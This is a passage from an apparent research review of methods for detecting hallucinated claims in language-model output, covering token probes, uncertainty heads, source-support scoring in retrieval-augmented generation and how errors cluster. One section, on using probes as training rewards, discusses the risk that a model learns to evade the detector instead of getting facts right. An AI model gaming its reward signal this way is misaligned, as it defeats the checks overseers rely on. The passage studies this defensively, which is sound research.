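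On the mathematics problems in MATH, the adapted probes separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of about 0.88 for both Llama models. Each solution's score was the highest score of any token in it, so the test doesn't show whether the probes can identify the faulty step.

### Stopping at a warning

A detector that runs while the model is writing can interrupt it. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token scored above 0.5, a program stopped the answer and replaced it with an admission such as "I don't know".

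Without the detector, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76 of every 100 questions and got about 21 right and 55 wrong. With the detector, it attempted 19 and got about half of them right. The detector removed 83% of the wrong answers, but also 55% of the right ones. The other four models lost between 46% and 71% of their right answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of right answers too large for practical use.

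Stopping at a warning would work even worse in long text. With a 10% false-alarm rate, a biography with 40 correct details would set off about four false alarms, so a program that stopped at the first one would rarely let the model finish. Marking the flagged detail or having the model reconsider it makes more sense.

### Small networks that score claims

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim as the unit and scores it with an uncertainty head, a network of about 10 million parameters attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. For each token, the head takes as input the probabilities of the most likely words and the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each of the last few tokens. The head processes the whole text with the claim's tokens marked, averages the results over those tokens,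 and returns one score.

GPT-4o split the training texts into claims and labelled them, which cost about $100 for one model's answers to 3,300 biography prompts. The tests used 100 prompts on each of eight topics. The results are areas under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of flagged claims that are false as the threshold gets looser. Guessing gives the share of false claims, so these figures aren't comparable with AUROC. This table is for Mistral 7B, with heads trained only on biographies:

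| Topic | Guessing | Claim-conditioned probability | Best earlier trained detector | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The advantage over claim-conditioned probability held on every new topic and in other languages. A head for Gemma 2 9B trained only on English biographies scored 0.58 in Russian, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German, compared with 0.49, 0.44 and 0.31 for claim-conditioned probability. Several of the researchers had helped design that older method, so they had little reason to make it look weak.

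Surprisingly, the head's score on biographies fell from 0.64 to 0.59 when it was given the model's hidden states, the same kind of input that the probes of Obeso and colleagues use. With hidden states, the head began to memorise its training data after one to three passes. Obeso and colleagues may have avoided this problem because a linear probe is much simpler than the head and they trained theirs on about 25,000 answers.

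The head adds 5% to the running time, not counting the time to split the text into claims. It also needs as input which tokens belong to each claim, so it can't produce a warning until the splitter has processed the sentence. Shelmanov and colleagues released versions that score tokens directly, but the results above are for claims.

### Do nonlinear probes do better?

A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it may miss patterns in how they combine. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced it with a small multilayer network trained on labelled answers to the LongFact and LongFact++ prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC on LongFact rose from 0.90 to 0.95. But at a 10% false-alarm rate, the share of false tokens detected rose only from 69% to 70%, and on HealthBench the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.95.

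These figures are for single tokens, many of which are easy to classify, so the 0.95 doesn't mean this probe beats the adapted one of Obeso and colleagues. The published results also seem to contain a mistake, because the accuracy in every row for a probe is identical to the AUROC to four decimal places, although the two measure different things. The evidence for nonlinear probes is therefore still weak, whereas adapting the model's weights improved AUROC on long answers for all five models Obeso and colleagues tested.

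### HalluEntity: false words in biographies

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a benchmark for finding the false parts of a text. It uses 157 ChatGPT biographies whose claims already had labels from FActScore. GPT-4o traced the labels back to the original words, and the researchers checked the result by hand. For example, one sentence gives a correct birth date and a false birthplace, Ramos Mejia, so only the birthplace is labeled false. The biographies contain 18,785 units, 15% of them false.

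The researchers call these units entities, but they include words like "he" and "on", which normally count as correct. This matters for the results, shown here for token probabilities from Llama 3 8B:

| Score | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 |
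| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Focus scores only keywords, such as names and nouns, and passes uncertainty from earlier words to later ones that depend on them. Ignoring function words gives it a large advantage. If half of the correct units were function words, a program that scored those zero and everything else at random would have an AUROC of 0.75. Yeh and colleagues found that Focus flags many correct names. At its best threshold, only 38% of the units it flagged were false.

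The test also puts token probabilities at a disadvantage. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but the probabilities come from 17 other models run on the finished text, so they don't measure ChatGPT's own uncertainty. Larger models mostly did no better than smaller ones.

Raw probabilities do badly partly because the models were least confident at the start of a sentence, where the choice of topic is still open, although false words were more common at the end. Of the first six words, 9% were false, compared with 36% of the last six.

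*Enoki* (2026) reports newer results on the same data. Its best method, which extracts facts from the text and verifies them, had an AUROC of 0.80 and an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.55. Prompting GPT-5.2 to mark the errors gave 0.78 and 0.37. The best method's AUROC is barely higher than that of Focus, but its AUPRC, which gives no credit for leaving function words unflagged, is clearly higher.

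### Mu-SHROOM: where does an error begin and end?

In Mu-SHROOM, a shared task at the SemEval workshop in 2025, teams marked false spans in language models' answers in 14 languages. One measure, intersection over union (IoU), is the amount of text marked by both the system and the human annotators, divided by the amount marked by either. Another is the correlation between the system's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked that character.

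*NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) describes a highly ranked system that averaged 0.53 for IoU and 0.57 for the correlation. These modest scores partly reflect disagreement about where an error starts and ends. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025) also reports that these boundaries are very hard to identify. If annotators mark "born in 2002" and a detector marks only "02", the IoU is 2/12, or 0.17, even though the detector has found the error. A probe that gives a high score to one token per span would therefore do badly on IoU but be just as useful as a warning.

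Several teams used large models to check finished answers. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one model propose false spans and three others vote on them, and came first in Arabic and Basque. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes using several models to imitate a group of human annotators with the help of outside knowledge, which was important in a small test. Mu-SHROOM therefore provides more evidence about locating errors afterwards than about detecting them during writing.

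### Using detectors to train the model

Since probes are cheap to run, they can also provide the reward when a model learns to correct itself. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with Google's Gemma 3 12B:

1. One probe locates a detail that someone could check, and a second estimates whether it is false.
2. If the second probe gives a warning, a program asks the model to keep, retract or correct the detail.
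3. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. They have learned to imitate grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma itself also judges whether the reply is readable and on topic.
4. Reinforcement learning uses these scores as the reward.

The rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing. The researchers estimate that grades from Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000.

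With the detectors running and the probes choosing the best of 32 replies to each warning, the number of false details fell by 58%, as graded by Gemini. Ten percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false statements, and 13 came from the retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from inserting these into the text, which led the model to make fewer errors afterwards. A retraction counts as a success here even though it doesn't give the reader the right answer.

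The detectors may matter as much as the training. The reduction was 31% when the trained model's corrections stayed outside the text, and about the same when the untrained model used the same detectors and had corrections inserted. Training barely changed the average number of checkable details per answer, from 63.6 to 63.4, so the trained model didn't simply say less. With corrections inserted, the average fell to 59.1, so a small part of the gain in that case may come from caution.

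Training against a detector can make it unreliable, because the model may learn to evade the detector instead of getting its facts right. To reduce this risk, the reward probes read the internal states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new replies. The trained model therefore couldn't raise its reward by changing its own internal states, so any remaining exploit had to come through the text, such as wording that the probes wrongly scored as accurate.

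Prasad and colleagues then had the reward probes choose among replies twice, once using the original model's internal states and once using the trained model's. The share of successful replies was essentially the same, so the probes still worked on the trained model. The comparison used a single training run and doesn't rule out misleading wording, although Gemini's grades of the corrections improved during training, which is evidence against it. But the probes had also learned from grades by Gemini, so its grades of the corrections wouldn't reveal a mistake that Gemini and the probes shared.

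The probes that give the warnings were never part of the reward. On the trained model's text, 85% to 88% of the details they flagged were false, but they found only 56% to 61% of all the false details.

### False relations between real things

The annotator of Obeso and colleagues marks a real name as false if it is wrong in its context, so a real city given as the wrong birthplace counts as an error. Errors are harder to locate when no single name or number is wrong. One span in their data states that the US Senate never ratified something "due to" Senator Henry Jackson's opposition. If he opposed it but the Senate rejected it for another reason, every name is correct and the error is in "due to". The annotator tends to label the whole phrase in such cases, which provides the probe with some training on relations but leaves no clear place in the text to flag the error.

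### Is 0.90 too good for these labels?

If the annotator made random errors at the rates found in the audit described earlier, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.89 when 40 in 100 details are false, and 0.78 when 20 in 100 are.

The adapted probe's AUROC of 0.90 is above both limits. Either the labels are more accurate on ordinary answers than on the texts made for the audit, or the probe has learned some of the annotator's mistakes. In the second case, its real AUROC could be well below 0.90. Hand-checking a few hundred spans where the probe and the annotator agree would help to settle this.

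### What does the probe read?

A probe on one model does almost as well when it is used on text from another model, even though it has no access to that model's internal states. This is evidence against the idea that probes work mainly by measuring how uncertain the model was when it wrote a detail. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly pick up signs of error that don't depend on the model.

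These signs have two possible explanations. The reading model may have learned the fact, so that a false date produces a different internal state from the true one. Or the probe may have learned only which kinds of detail tend to be wrong, as with the models trained to state their confidence. Probes on larger models did better, which favours the first explanation, although those models also had more trainable parameters in their adapted layers. The first explanation also fits the finding that all the probes did worse on text by larger models, which probably contains more facts that a smaller model hasn't learned.

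The probe does more than flag risky categories, because its AUROC was similar within each type of detail, such as dates or organisations. A rule that all dates are doubtful can't rank one date above another. But the probe may be detecting obscurity, which varies within each type and which none of these tests controls for. A test could control for it by giving the probe pairs of sentences about the same person that differ only in the date. If the probe can still pick out the false date, it must be using knowledge of the fact. If it can't, it will tend to flag true but obscure details and miss false ones that look ordinary.

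## What does confidence mean when the text is based on a source?

Language models often write from a source text, such as an article to summarise. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. Whether the source supports a claim in the model's output is a separate question from whether the claim is true, so one confidence score can't measure both.

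### Four combinations of support and truth

Suppose an article correctly gives Madonna's birthplace as Bay City, Michigan, but wrongly adds that she has won 20 Grammys. A summary of the article could contain any of these claims:

| Claim in the summary | Does the article support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Bay City | yes | yes |
| She has won 20 Grammys | yes | no |
| She has won a Golden Globe | no | yes |
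| She was born in Detroit | no | no |

The claim about the Grammys is false, but it accurately repeats the article. The claim about the Golden Globe is true but isn't in the article, so the model must have recalled it from training. If the summary gave the correct number of Grammys, seven, it would contradict the article.

Researchers disagree about whether true but unsupported claims are errors. For *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues had human annotators mark every unsupported span in 17,790 texts that six models from 2023 wrote to answer everyday questions, describe businesses or summarise news. The annotators noted that 13.5% of the marked spans might be true. The share was 29% in the answers and 8% in the summaries. Niu and colleagues still count these spans as errors because models often get details wrong when they rely on memory. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which checks biomedical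 answers claim by claim, counts only contradicted claims as hallucinations.

### Why the usual scores mix the two up

With the article in the prompt, the model might write "20" before "Grammys" with a probability of 0.98, and all ten sampled summaries might repeat the number. Token probability and agreement between samples would then both give a false claim high confidence. The claim about the Golden Globe is true, but nothing in the article suggests it, so it might have a low token probability and appear in only one of the ten summaries, which would give it low confidence by both measures.

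High scores aren't reliable evidence of support either, since a model can be just as sure of a well-known fact that the article omits. Niu and colleagues tested whether agreement between samples could reveal unsupported text by comparing each text with three more from the same model. Fewer than a third of the summaries this method flagged had an unsupported span, and it missed 43% of all the summaries that had one.

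### FRANQ: separate estimates for supported and unsupported claims

FRANQ estimates whether a claim is true, but uses source support to decide how. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed it for answers that mix retrieved information with parametric knowledge. Several of them had also worked on claim-conditioned probability. For long answers, the method has five steps:

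1. GPT-4o splits the answer into claims and matches each one to its original words.
2. AlignScore, a small model trained to judge whether one text agrees with another, estimates the probability that the passages support the claim.
3. To estimate truth if the claim is supported, a program multiplies the probabilities of the claim's tokens, with the passages in the prompt. A supported claim can still be a wrong answer, for instance if the model picks the wrong name from a passage.
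4. To estimate truth if the claim is unsupported, the model processes the same answer again without the passages, and the program multiplies the new probabilities. This requires no new text.
5. The program converts both products into usable probabilities with curves fitted to labelled examples, one curve for supported claims and one for unsupported claims. It then averages the two, weighted by the probability of support.

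If $s$ means that the passages support the claim, the result is

$$P(\text{true})=P(s)\,P(\text{true}\mid s)+\big(1-P(s)\big)\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{not }s)$$

Suppose the probability of support is 0.8, and the claim has a 0.95 chance of being true if it is supported and 0.4 if it isn't. FRANQ's confidence is then

$$0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.4=0.76+0.08=0.84$$

A claim whose probability of support is only 0.1 can also score 0.84 if its chance of being true without support is 0.83. A reader therefore can't tell from FRANQ's final score whether the passages support the claim. To show this, a program has to report the probability of support separately.

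A source often supports a claim only partly. According to one passage in the study, most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days. The model generated the claim that this period is the best time to harvest them, which is plausible but goes further than the passage. The claim's AlignScore was 0.61. More than 40% of claims scored between 0.1 and 0.9, and rounding the scores to 0 or 1 generally made FRANQ perform worse.

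### How well does FRANQ work?

Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ on long answers to 76 questions. They took 44 from RAGTruth, choosing those that had led to the most errors, and GPT-4 wrote the other 32, on technical subjects. In each prompt, they gave the model three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and instructed it to take half of its claims from the passages and half from its own knowledge.

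GPT-4o with web search labelled whether each claim was true and whether the passages supported it, and people rechecked every claim it had labelled false or unverifiable. About 90% of the claims were true, but the passages supported only 35% to 45%, depending on the model. Treating every unsupported claim as false would therefore have been wrong most of the time.

The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) for truth, where higher is better:

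| Score | Llama 3B | Falcon 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities, with passages | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Product of token probabilities, without passages | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| P(True) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| AlignScore (support only) | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
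| FRANQ, uncalibrated | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| FRANQ, calibrated on all claims together | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| FRANQ, calibrated separately | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The separately calibrated version, which is Fadeeva and colleagues' main method, beats all the older scores for three of the four models and is slightly behind claim-conditioned probability for Gemma 4B. The version calibrated on all claims together gives both the best and the worst FRANQ results, and each test set has only about 25 to 70 false claims, so chance may explain much of this version's 0.40 for Gemma 4B.

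Even where FRANQ does best, it is weak at telling false claims from true ones. For Llama 3B, the main version has an AUROC of 0.64. Its area under the precision-recall curve is 0.14, compared with about 0.06 for guessing, which means that roughly six of every seven claims it flags are true. Its calibration error is only 0.03, but a method that gives every claim the same score can achieve that too.

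Mistakes in the labels make these results less certain. After the recheck, about 9% of the labels on Llama 3B's claims were still wrong, while only 6% of the claims were labelled false. Most of the remaining mistakes are probably untrue or unverifiable claims that GPT-4o had labelled true, since nobody systematically rechecked the claims with that label.

The parts of FRANQ provide clearer evidence that support and truth need different scores. For Llama 3B, AlignScore separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.86, but its AUROC for truth among unsupported claims was 0.48, no better than guessing. Token probabilities computed without the passages had an AUROC of 0.67 for truth among unsupported claims but only 0.27 for support, which means that unsupported claims usually got higher probabilities than supported ones.

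This contrast is probably stronger than it would be in normal use, because the prompt asked for half the claims to come from memory. Many real systems tell the model to use only the passages. FRANQ's results depended mostly on how it scored unsupported claims, so it may help less where those are rare.

### Checking source support alone

The most direct way to check support is to compare each claim with the source. An NLI model or AlignScore can do this without access to the model that wrote the text, and a large language model can do it with suitable instructions. But on RAGTruth, GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, marked too much text as unsupported. Only 18% of the text it marked, measured by length, was unsupported according to the annotators.

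Detectors trained on RAGTruth do better. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained small models that take the source, question and answer together as input and estimate the probability that each answer token is unsupported. Neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 form a span. The larger version has 396 million parameters, and the models can check 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor.

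The table gives the larger version's F1 scores for detecting whether a text has any unsupported span and for marking those spans. The last column gives the share of unsupported text that the larger version marks.

| Task | F1, whole texts | F1, spans | Unsupported text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.70 | 0.64 | 62% |
| Describing businesses | 0.89 | 0.60 | 56% |
| Summarising news | 0.60 | 0.45 | 35% |
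| **All tasks** | **0.79** | **0.59** | **54%** |

In summaries, LettuceDetect misses about two thirds of the unsupported text. For whole texts, a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters scored higher, at 0.84, so LettuceDetect's main advantages are its speed and its ability to mark spans.

RAGTruth's annotators also missed many unsupported spans, according to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), which uses a more complete set of labels for 408 of the texts. Some of GPT-4-turbo's apparent false alarms may therefore have been real errors. A detector trained on the original labels may also have learned to overlook the kinds of error the annotators missed. There are few alternatives to RAGTruth, and *SHAM-Bench* (2026) names only one other dataset with human span labels for several tasks.

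### Probes for text based on a source

Probes can detect both claims that a source doesn't support and errors in facts recalled from training. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes on the internal states of Llama 2 13B for three tasks. The best probes for detecting whether a response had any unsupported span had an F1 of 0.75 on news summaries, 0.94 on dialogue based on a sentence from Wikipedia, and 0.90 on restaurant descriptions.

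The best NLI method had an F1 of 0.68 on the summaries. Average token probability had an F1 of 0.64 there, but on the other two tasks it was barely better than random flagging. An expert who checked the same responses had an F1 of 0.55 on the summaries and did much better on the other tasks, where the sources were short. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest the summaries were hard to check because the news articles were long.

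The probes worked poorly on tasks they hadn't been trained on. Training on artificial errors also lowered the F1 on natural ones, for example from 0.90 to 0.71 for restaurant descriptions. A developer would therefore need labelled errors from the actual task. The probes were better at detecting additions to the source than contradictions of it, which is a drawback for summaries, where contradictions are often more serious.

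### Comparing the model with and without the source

If a claim comes from the source, removing the source should change how the model processes it. FRANQ uses this comparison for token probabilities, and CORTEX uses it for internal states. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, have an open model read a finished answer twice, once with the retrieved passages and once without. For each token $i$, they subtract one internal state from the other:

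$$\Delta h_i=h_i^{\text{with}}-h_i^{\text{without}}$$

A later part of an answer may depend on the passages only through an earlier part, so the method also computes how much the change at a token differs from the changes at the earlier tokens it draws on. A small network trained on labelled answers turns both results into a score, and a final step smooths the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label.

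On RAGTruth's questions, CORTEX had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 for single tokens, depending on which model read the answers. A probe that used only the states computed with the passages present had 0.88 to 0.89, and token probability had 0.47. As in HalluEntity, the token probabilities came from the model that read the answers, not the one that wrote them. Models from 2023 wrote the answers, so these tests don't show how well CORTEX finds errors made by newer models.

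The comparison accounts for only part of the gain. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, the AUROC was 0.88 for the ordinary probe, 0.91 for the difference in states alone and 0.94 for the full method. Smoothing, which can be added to any detector, produced more than half of the improvement from 0.91 to 0.94.

Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the source measures the source's influence, which isn't quite the same as its support. If the model already knows that Madonna is an American singer, an article that says so may hardly change its probabilities. The probability of the false number of Grammys may rise from 0.05 without the article to 0.98 with it. Training on labelled examples can correct for some well-known facts, but no comparison of this kind can show that the article is right.

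### Long reports and several documents

Long sources seem to make errors more common and harder to find. In RAGTruth's news summaries, the average number of unsupported spans rose from 0.29 for the shortest third of the sources to 0.44 for the longest third. The longest source had only 1,422 words, so we can't assume the results apply to a report based on hundreds of pages. LettuceDetect's training inputs were limited to 4,096 tokens. For longer sources, a program has to select or divide the text, and may then leave out the sentence that supports a claim.

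Using several documents creates further problems. Suppose a report about a company draws on two documents, A and B. The table shows invented probabilities that each document, or both together, support a claim:

| Claim in the report | A alone | B alone | A and B together | Cited source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales doubled from 2024 to 2025 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | A and B |
| The factory has 400 workers | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.50 | A |
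| The factory opened in 2019 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.95 | B |

Document A gives the sales for 2024 and document B gives the sales for 2025, so only the two together support the first claim. A program that checks one document at a time would reject it. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes questions that require combining Wikipedia articles, but it evaluates whole answers, so it doesn't show whether a detector can judge the individual claims in them.

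The documents conflict on the number of workers, which B gives as 350. Taking the highest score would hide this conflict, while averaging the scores would make the claim look partly supported. To show the conflict, a program should also keep the probability that each document contradicts the claim.

When the source may be wrong, its support for a claim is weak evidence that the claim is true. In a test with short questions, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o insert false dates, names and other details into half of the retrieved passages. AlignScore's PRR for truth fell to −0.03, while FRANQ reached 0.48, slightly above the 0.45 for semantic entropy. For claims that the passages supported, the most useful score was the probability the model gave the claim's tokens without seeing the passages. That score helps only if the model learned the correct fact in training.

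A system can also try to keep bad passages out of the prompt. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) first select passages that probably come from the correct source, then estimate whether the answer agrees with them. This guards against irrelevant passages, but a relevant document can still be wrong.

The claim about the factory's opening is well supported, but it cites the wrong document. B exists and may be reliable, but it doesn't mention the date. To catch this error, a program has to compare each claim with the document it cites, not with everything the model read. RAGTruth can't directly test such a program because its labels don't link the text to the matching parts of the source, as *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) points out.

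### What a summariser, a search assistant and a report writer need

A summariser mainly needs confidence that the source supports each claim, because its job is to report what the document says. If the article gives the wrong number of Grammys, a faithful summary should attribute that number to the article or leave it out, not silently correct it. A separate warning that the number is probably false would still help the reader. Source support is also the priority for a customer service program that is allowed to use only approved documents, an example Furumai and colleagues give.

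A search assistant needs to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, since people usually ask about the world rather than about the passages it retrieved. It should also show which claims its sources support, so that readers know which ones they can check by following a link and which come from the model's memory. A score like FRANQ's can rank the claims by likely truth, but the assistant shouldn't present it beside a citation as a measure of how well the citation supports the claim.

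A report writer needs both the probability that a claim is true and a separate measure of how well each cited document supports it. A claim that is probably true but lacks support needs a source. If a claim has good support but is probably false, or if the documents disagree, the writer should look for independent evidence or describe the disagreement in the report.

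## How do claims depend on one another, and how are their scores combined?

The claims in a text tend to be right or wrong together, as the earlier comparison of claims and sentences suggested. This matters a great deal when estimating how likely the whole text is to be free of errors, though it hardly matters to a reader checking one claim.

### Why errors come together

Sometimes one claim implies another, as with the overlapping claims about Michael Collins's Apollo mission. The splitter creates this kind of dependence, and merging overlapping claims removes most of it.

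Claims can also depend on the same mistaken identity. Fan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write five biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. One describes him as an Irish architect with his own firm, a landmark tower and two awards, and all 11 of its claims are false. The firm, the tower and the awards match no verifiable facts, so the model probably invented them to fit the profession it had already given him. Researchers call this snowballing, because the model continues from its own earlier error. If the model had instead confused Byrne with a real architect, the claims might all be true of that other man.

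Errors also occur together when the whole subject is unfamiliar. A model that knows almost nothing about a person may guess the birthplace, the university and the employer separately. All of these guesses are likely to be wrong, even though none causes another. Fan and colleagues measured how well five models' long texts agreed with the same models' answers to separate short questions, where 1 means no contradiction. The scores were 0.91 to 0.97 on LongFact, but on biographies they were only 0.68 to 0.82 for four of the models and 0.93 for GPT-4o. The biography scores were probably lower because most of the biographies were of lesser-known people.

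These causes require different remedies. Correcting Byrne's profession early might stop the model from inventing a firm for him, but correcting a guessed birthplace would not help it recall his university.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a certain number is prime. The models often gave a wrong answer straight away and then supported it with false statements, such as factors that the number doesn't have. When the researchers asked about those statements separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of these errors. The models date from 2023, though, and a biography seldom requires a model to start with a yes or no.

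### Corrupting and repairing earlier units

In the SALT tests, the next unit was correct only about half the time once 15% of the earlier units were wrong. This alone doesn't show that early errors cause later ones, since a question that is hard for the model would produce errors throughout. Amit and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on the DNA task:

1. They took a model's answer up to a chosen letter and left the question unchanged.
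2. They replaced some of the correct letters with wrong ones, or some of the wrong letters with correct ones.
3. They had the model write the next letter again and compared the result with what it wrote after its original letters.

This is possible in the DNA task because each letter of the answer depends only on the letter in the same position in the question, so changing the 40th letter of the answer doesn't change what the 60th should be. Prose has no such fixed positions. If someone changed Byrne's profession from architect to engineer, a sentence about his buildings would no longer fit, and the model would probably write a different claim instead of a more accurate version of the same one.

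The experiment covered about 51,000 cases, including the originals. In this table, the figures for the whole prefix (everything the model has written so far) take the last ten letters into account, and vice versa:

| Part of the answer | Effect of going from 0% to 100% correct | Average effect of repairs | Average effect of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prefix | +0.37 | +0.08 | −0.21 |
| Last ten letters | +0.19 | +0.03 | −0.16 |

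The effects are changes in the probability that the next letter is correct. The first column gives the average slope, so raising the share of correct letters in the whole prefix by ten percentage points adds about 3.7 percentage points to that probability. The same rise in the last ten letters adds about 1.9 points.

The whole prefix therefore has about twice the effect of the last ten letters for the same change in the share of correct letters, but a recent error can still do more harm than a distant one because it lowers both shares. After 50 letters, any error lowers the share for the whole prefix by 2 points, and an error in the last ten also lowers the share for those ten by 10 points. By the slopes in the table, the distant error would cause a drop of about 0.7 points and the recent one about 2.6. These estimates are rough because the real curves aren't straight.

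The harm from corruption was larger than the benefit from repairs. Amit and colleagues caution that they chose the altered letters at random and that natural errors may have different effects. For prose, the closest evidence is the experiments by Prasad and colleagues described earlier, in which a model made fewer false statements after a program inserted corrections into its text.

Amit and colleagues also estimated the effect of length by comparing positions where the earlier letters were equally accurate. They did not vary length experimentally, so this is an association. The probability of a correct letter fell by 0.43 over the range of lengths, with 95% of that fall occurring by about the 67th letter. They call the effect bounded, but it is substantial. According to their fitted curves, the probability of a correct letter after an entirely correct prefix falls from 0.92 near the start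 to about 0.23 in the longest answers, no better than guessing among four letters. The models seem to lose their place in the string even without earlier mistakes.

### What dependence changes, and what it doesn't

Suppose a text has 25 claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true. Let $p_i$ be the probability that claim $i$ is true, and let $X_i$ be 1 if it is false and 0 otherwise. The expected number of errors is

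$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i\Big]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[X_i]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)=25\times0.05=1.25$$

Dependence between errors makes no difference here, because expected values add up whether or not the errors are related. Dividing by $n$ gives the expected factual precision, which is the average of the probabilities, 0.95. The scores have to be calibrated for this particular kind of text, because scores calibrated over a mixed collection can still be too high for obscure people and too low for famous ones.

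The chance that all 25 claims are true is a different matter. If the errors are independent, it is $0.95^{25}\approx0.28$. Without that assumption, one can only give limits. The whole text can't be more likely to be free of errors than its least certain claim is to be true. And the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual chances of error. Together,

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_{i}(1-p_i)\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{all true})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

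Here the sum is 1.25, so the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 0.95. Both are possible. Imagine 20 equally likely versions of the text, with each claim false in exactly one of them:

| How the errors are distributed | Average number of errors | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| One version contains all 25 errors | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Every version contains one or two errors | 1.25 | 0 |
| Independent errors, for comparison | 1.25 | 0.28 |

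Multiplying the claim scores therefore gives the chance of an error-free text only if the errors are independent. When errors tend to occur together, as in the biographies, the product is usually too low.

Dependence also makes individual texts differ more from the average. If all claims have the same probability $p$ and the errors in every pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the number of errors is

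$$n\,p(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

With 25 claims and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the variance is 5.8 times what it would be if the errors were independent. The 25 claims therefore give only about as much information about a model's accuracy as four independent ones, so a test needs many subjects as well as many claims.

### IUQ: doubt that carries forward

If three of five biographies call Byrne an architect, that claim has 60% support even though it is false. IUQ (April 2026) looks for such cases by asking the model the short questions described earlier about each claim, without showing it the biography. The model then estimates how much its answers contradict the claims up to that point.

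Let $Q_i$ be the set of questions about claim $c_i$, and let $X_{q,i}$ be the estimated contradiction between the answers to question $q$ and the claims $c_1,\dots,c_i$. The claim's faithfulness is

$$F(c_i)=1-\frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q\in Q_i}X_{q,i}$$

Faithfulness here means agreement with the model's own answers, not with a source. The doubt about a claim is $1-F(c_i)$. IUQ adds the doubt about earlier claims to it, with an influence that decays exponentially:

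$$W(c_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big(1-F(c_j)\big)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

When asked for Byrne's profession three times, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. The first three claims had doubts of 0.83, 0.60 and 0.42. If a claim's influence halves with each later claim, the third claim's total is $0.42+0.30+0.21=0.93$, so more than half of it comes from the earlier claims. The estimates of contradiction are unreliable, since the model scored the answer "architect" as half contradicting the claim that he is an Irish architect.

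The last step combines the doubt with $S(c_i)$, the share of sampled responses that support the claim:

$$U(c_i)=S(c_i)\,W(c_i)$$

Fan and colleagues call $U$ the uncertainty, but the printed formula can't be right, because it gives a claim with more support a higher uncertainty than an equally doubtful claim with less. They also write that low faithfulness should reduce the weight of the support, which would require a factor that falls as doubt rises. Their program presumably uses such a factor, since the results are good.

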